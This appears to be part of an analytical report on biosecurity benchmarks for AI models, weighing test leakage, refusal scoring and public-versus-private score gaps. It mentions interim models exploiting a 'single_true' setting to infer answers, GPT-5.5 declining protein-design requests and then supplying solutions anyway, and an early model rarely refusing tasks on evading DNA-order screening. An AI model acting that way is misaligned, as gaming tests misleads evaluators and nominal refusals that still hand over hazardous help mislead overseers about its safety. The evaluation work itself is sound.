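SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the organisation built its best-known test. It recruited virologists with an average of nearly six years' research experience, and 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test omits a small part of virology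 that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

The web-search check makes it less likely that a model can repeat a published answer, but doesn't rule it out. A model may have been trained on specialist papers that a non-expert wouldn't find, and papers published since SecureBio's check may contain answers that nobody had written down before.

The experts averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match each person's expertise. In results SecureBio announced in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered. Scores have kept rising. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert who had taken the test. GPT-6 Astra reached 57.8% in September, not counting questions it refused. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra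 Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models across its biology tests and no distinct step up in ability.

SecureBio does not appear to have released a public counterpart to the test, so nobody can calculate a gap.

The public can't download the test, but the developers with the most reason to care about the score have the questions. TakeoverBench quotes Anthropic's statement that major AI companies share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI runs the questions itself, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a version of the test.

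### What privacy doesn't prevent

Virology questions kept off the web can still end up in developers' own test files and logs, and outside studies can expose them too. In the experiment that compared novices with and without language models, some participants could consult models while answering questions from this test, so parts of those questions presumably reached the companies running the models.

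A developer can also change a model in response to a private test without training on its questions. When SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's outer filters switched off, the model rarely refused a task about evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. The change was probably good for safety, but any later score on that task would mostly measure the new refusals, which the public would have had no part in causing. In the gap formula, this would count as negative leakage, because knowledge of the private questions would have lowered the private score.

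Private tests can also contain shortcuts. In one test, which OpenAI has since retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI didn't tell the model that. Some interim versions of its models inferred this from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". With that information, a model could presumably score about 20% by guessing, which is two-thirds of OpenAI's 30% warning line. The released version of Astra scored 0.0%.

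Mistakes in the official answers can make a test understate what AI models know. SecureBio found a few virology questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. If the models are right, their scores are slightly too low. Such questions could also help detect a leak. After confirming that an official answer was wrong, SecureBio could keep the question in the test without counting it toward the score. A strong model that suddenly started giving the wrong official answer would probably have seen the answer key.

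OpenAI's newer biology tests use unpublished experimental results to protect against memorised answers. In one, the model predicts how well proteins from three newly studied bat coronaviruses let a virus enter the cells of different mammals. Refusals don't seem to have distorted this test much, since Astra scored 0.42 and a version without refusal training scored 0.45. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The protection ends when the academics publish their work, so each result needs a date after which testers stop trusting it.

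### SecureBio's private tests compared

The virology test has no public split, so one might compare it with other biology tests. SecureBio has three others, all non-public according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers basic laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on viruses that experts consider especially dangerous if misused. Both follow the virology test's design but have no images. World-Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It asks for written answers, which SecureBio grades against lists of points that an answer must or must not contain.

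The table gives results for three OpenAI models. The GPT-5.5 scores are from SecureBio's April report. The others are SecureBio results that OpenAI published in its reports on the two later models.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.0% | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| Molecular biology | 56.2% | 60.0% | not given |
| Human pathogens | 64.7% | 68.4% | 65.9% |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2% | 68.3% | 61.6% |

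GPT-5.5 scored 12.7 points higher on SecureBio's human pathogen test than on its virology test. Both tests are private, and the model refused almost no questions on either. The difference more likely comes from the images in two-thirds of the virology questions and from differences in difficulty between the tests. If the pathogen test had been public, many readers would have attributed the difference to exposure of its questions.

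The same model can also get different scores on the same test. SecureBio measured 53.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio, but later reports put GPT-5.5 at 59.7%. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the pathogen test, OpenAI's two reports give 68.4% and 66.5%. The first report used the strongest configuration for each test, which may explain the difference.

SecureBio's margins of error don't include the variation that comes from which questions it happened to write. It reports ±0.3 points for GPT-5.5 on virology and ±0.6 on World-Class Bio. These margins are apparently so small because the model attempted every question at least ten times. With the variation from question choice included, the standard errors would be nearly 3 points for virology and up to about 5 for World-Class Bio.

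Changes over time are slightly more informative because they remove fixed differences in difficulty between tests. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the virology score rose by about 4 points while the other two scores fell. A leak could have caused this, since developers share the virology test most widely, but so could better image reading, since it is the only test with images. The change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol does not support a leak, because the virology score rose the least.

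SecureBio could separate the two explanations by separately reporting Astra's score on the 101 virology questions without images, as it did for GPT-5.5. If Astra improved only on the questions with images, better image reading would be the obvious cause.

Astra also scored 57.7% on a second version of the virology test, almost exactly its score on the first. OpenAI's report doesn't describe the second version. If it consists of new, equally difficult questions that no developer had seen, the matching scores are decent evidence against a large leak. With 322 questions in each version, they would limit a leak's effect on the score to roughly 8 points. If SecureBio only revised the old questions, the match is very weak evidence against a leak.

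### OpenAI's public and private protocol questions

OpenAI's reports contain the closest thing to a comparison of public and private tests in biology. For the public test, OpenAI took the 108 published ProtocolQA questions from LAB-Bench and removed the multiple-choice options, so the model has to write a short answer. For the private test, it built TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions that also require short written answers. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories, changed several steps if a protocol came from a publication, and wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each.

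The table shows Astra's scores on these two tests and on OpenAI's other two tests of laboratory skill. OpenAI reports each score twice, once with refusals marked wrong and once with refusals marked right. The column that leaves refusals out is calculated from those two figures, assuming that every refused answer originally scored zero.

| Test | Warning line | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
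|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, written answers (public source) | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench (private) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |
| Gryphon multiple choice (private) | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Virology (private) | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |

Astra scored lower on the public test than on any private one. The public score minus each private score is −7, −22 and −14 points with refusals marked wrong, and −18, −45 and −18 points with refusals marked right. These gaps are far too large and varied to support the common inference that publication lowered the public score and made Astra look less dangerous than it is.

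Differences in format explain much of these results. A model that guesses on the four-option Gryphon questions will get about a quarter of them right, but guessing rarely works when it has to write the answer. The virology test includes images and gives no credit for a partly correct selection. OpenAI notes that removing the options made ProtocolQA harder. If it had kept the multiple-choice format, Astra's public score would probably have been higher, and the gap with TroubleshootingBench could well have been positive instead of negative, even with the same public questions.

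How refusals are scored matters almost as much. When OpenAI counts refusals as correct, a model can score higher by refusing more. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training rather than new abilities. SecureBio leaves refusals out, which can raise a cautious model's score if it refuses the harder questions. By this method, Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test even though it refused more than 90% of the questions. A model that refuses also doesn't always withhold the answer. On several of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 declined the request and then supplied part or all of the solution.

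### The gap formula applied to Astra

ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are the best pair for the formula because both require short written answers about failed protocols. With refusals marked wrong, the gap is −7.1 points (41.4 − 48.4, calculated before rounding). The 95% interval is about ±12 points, so chance could account for the whole gap.

The formula assumes that a shared error affects both scores equally, and refusals clearly don't. They cost Astra up to 4.0 points on ProtocolQA and up to 15.0 on TroubleshootingBench. The error therefore needs a separate term for each test, c₁ for the public one and c₂ for the private one:

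gap = d + m − s − l + (c₁ − c₂).

| Term | What is known for Astra |
|---|---|
| Gap | −7.1 points, or −18.1 with refusals marked right |
| Unexposed full-effort score (T) | Unknown |
| Memorisation effect (m) | Unknown; most of the risk comes from the original questions, public since July 2024 |
| Suppression effect (s) | Unknown, but suppression through refusals can't exceed 4.0 points |
| Difficulty difference (d) | About +17.6 for human experts; unknown for models |
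| Leakage (l) | Unknown; OpenAI describes the private procedures as uncontaminated |
| Other errors (c₁ and c₂) | Refusals account for up to −4.0 and −15.0; effects of prompts and marking unknown |

The estimate of d comes from OpenAI's warning lines. Experts at the 80th percentile scored 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, so people found the public questions much easier. If the same were true of Astra, it should have scored far higher on the public test than on the private one. Marking refusals right and subtracting d leaves

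m − s − l = −18.1 − 17.6 = −35.7 points.

Exposure could explain this gap only if publication had lowered Astra's score on the public questions by about 36 points, or if leaks had raised its score on the private questions by a similar amount. Neither is plausible. Refusals account for at most 4 points on the public questions, which cover ordinary laboratory work that a developer has little reason to suppress.

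It is much more likely that the human estimate of d is wrong for Astra. Different experts took the two tests, 19 for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench, so a single strong or weak scientist could have shifted either baseline. Marking may also differ between the tests. A failed experiment often has several possible causes, and a question written for multiple choice may not make clear which one the examiner wants. In LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues tell models to name only one important error, because models tend to suggest several changes. If OpenAI's marking penalises such lists, the public score could be well below the model's real skill.

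Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't establish whether exposure to ProtocolQA affected Astra's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on ProtocolQA and 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, a gap of −4.5 points. Subtracting that from Astra's gap of −7.1 leaves −2.6 points, which is much smaller than the uncertainty and could come from Astra's extra refusals. Both models also appeared long after ProtocolQA, so any shared exposure effect would cancel out in the comparison.

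The error of the public score is m − s + c₁. Its sign is unknown because memorisation may have raised the score, while refusals and strict marking may have lowered it. OpenAI did not rely on this test alone, and treated Astra as High even though the model fell below the warning line on ProtocolQA. The public score also deserves little weight because it is unclear what spotting a planted error in a public protocol shows about danger. As Ho and Berg point out, someone trying to cause harm could look up the correct version.

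### What test owners would need to publish

FutureHouse could provide a useful comparison without releasing any new questions. It would need to explain how it chose the private fifth of LAB-Bench and publish each model's public and private scores by category, including scores for the models it tested before July 2024. These older models would supply the placebo gap. The categories together have about 490 private questions, enough for an interval of roughly ±5 points if each category is about equally hard in the public and private parts.

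To measure the effect of publication, SecureBio would have to test current models and then release a random share of its less sensitive virology questions. Without publishing anything, it could look for leaks by comparing scores on questions that developers already have with scores on new ones. For that comparison, outsiders would need to know how many questions in the second version are new, when SecureBio wrote them, and which companies have had them. The size of the original test is also uncertain, since OpenAI reported 350 questions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 322 for Astra.

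TroubleshootingBench may be the easiest test to start with, because OpenAI is thinking of retiring it. OpenAI could check the protocols for hazards, randomly choose half of the safe ones, and publish each with all three of its questions. With 78 questions in each half, the interval would be about ±16 points, so the comparison could detect only a very large effect in later models.

All three owners could also publish a results table with no question text. Each row would give a question's anonymous number and category, whether the question has an image, and whether each attempt was right, wrong or refused. Outsiders could then calculate the uncertainty, treat refusals as they preferred, and compare results on similar questions. The table would also have to state the prompts, tools and model version.

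An existing disclosure standard could accommodate most of the details needed to compare public and private results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes what companies should disclose about chemical and biological tests, including what a test measures, how the company ran it and how the result affected decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with that standard, and notes that developers describe variants of the same virology test differently. Listing each part of a test on a separate line, with its number of questions, the date of any release and the number of refusals, would make a system card only slightly longer.
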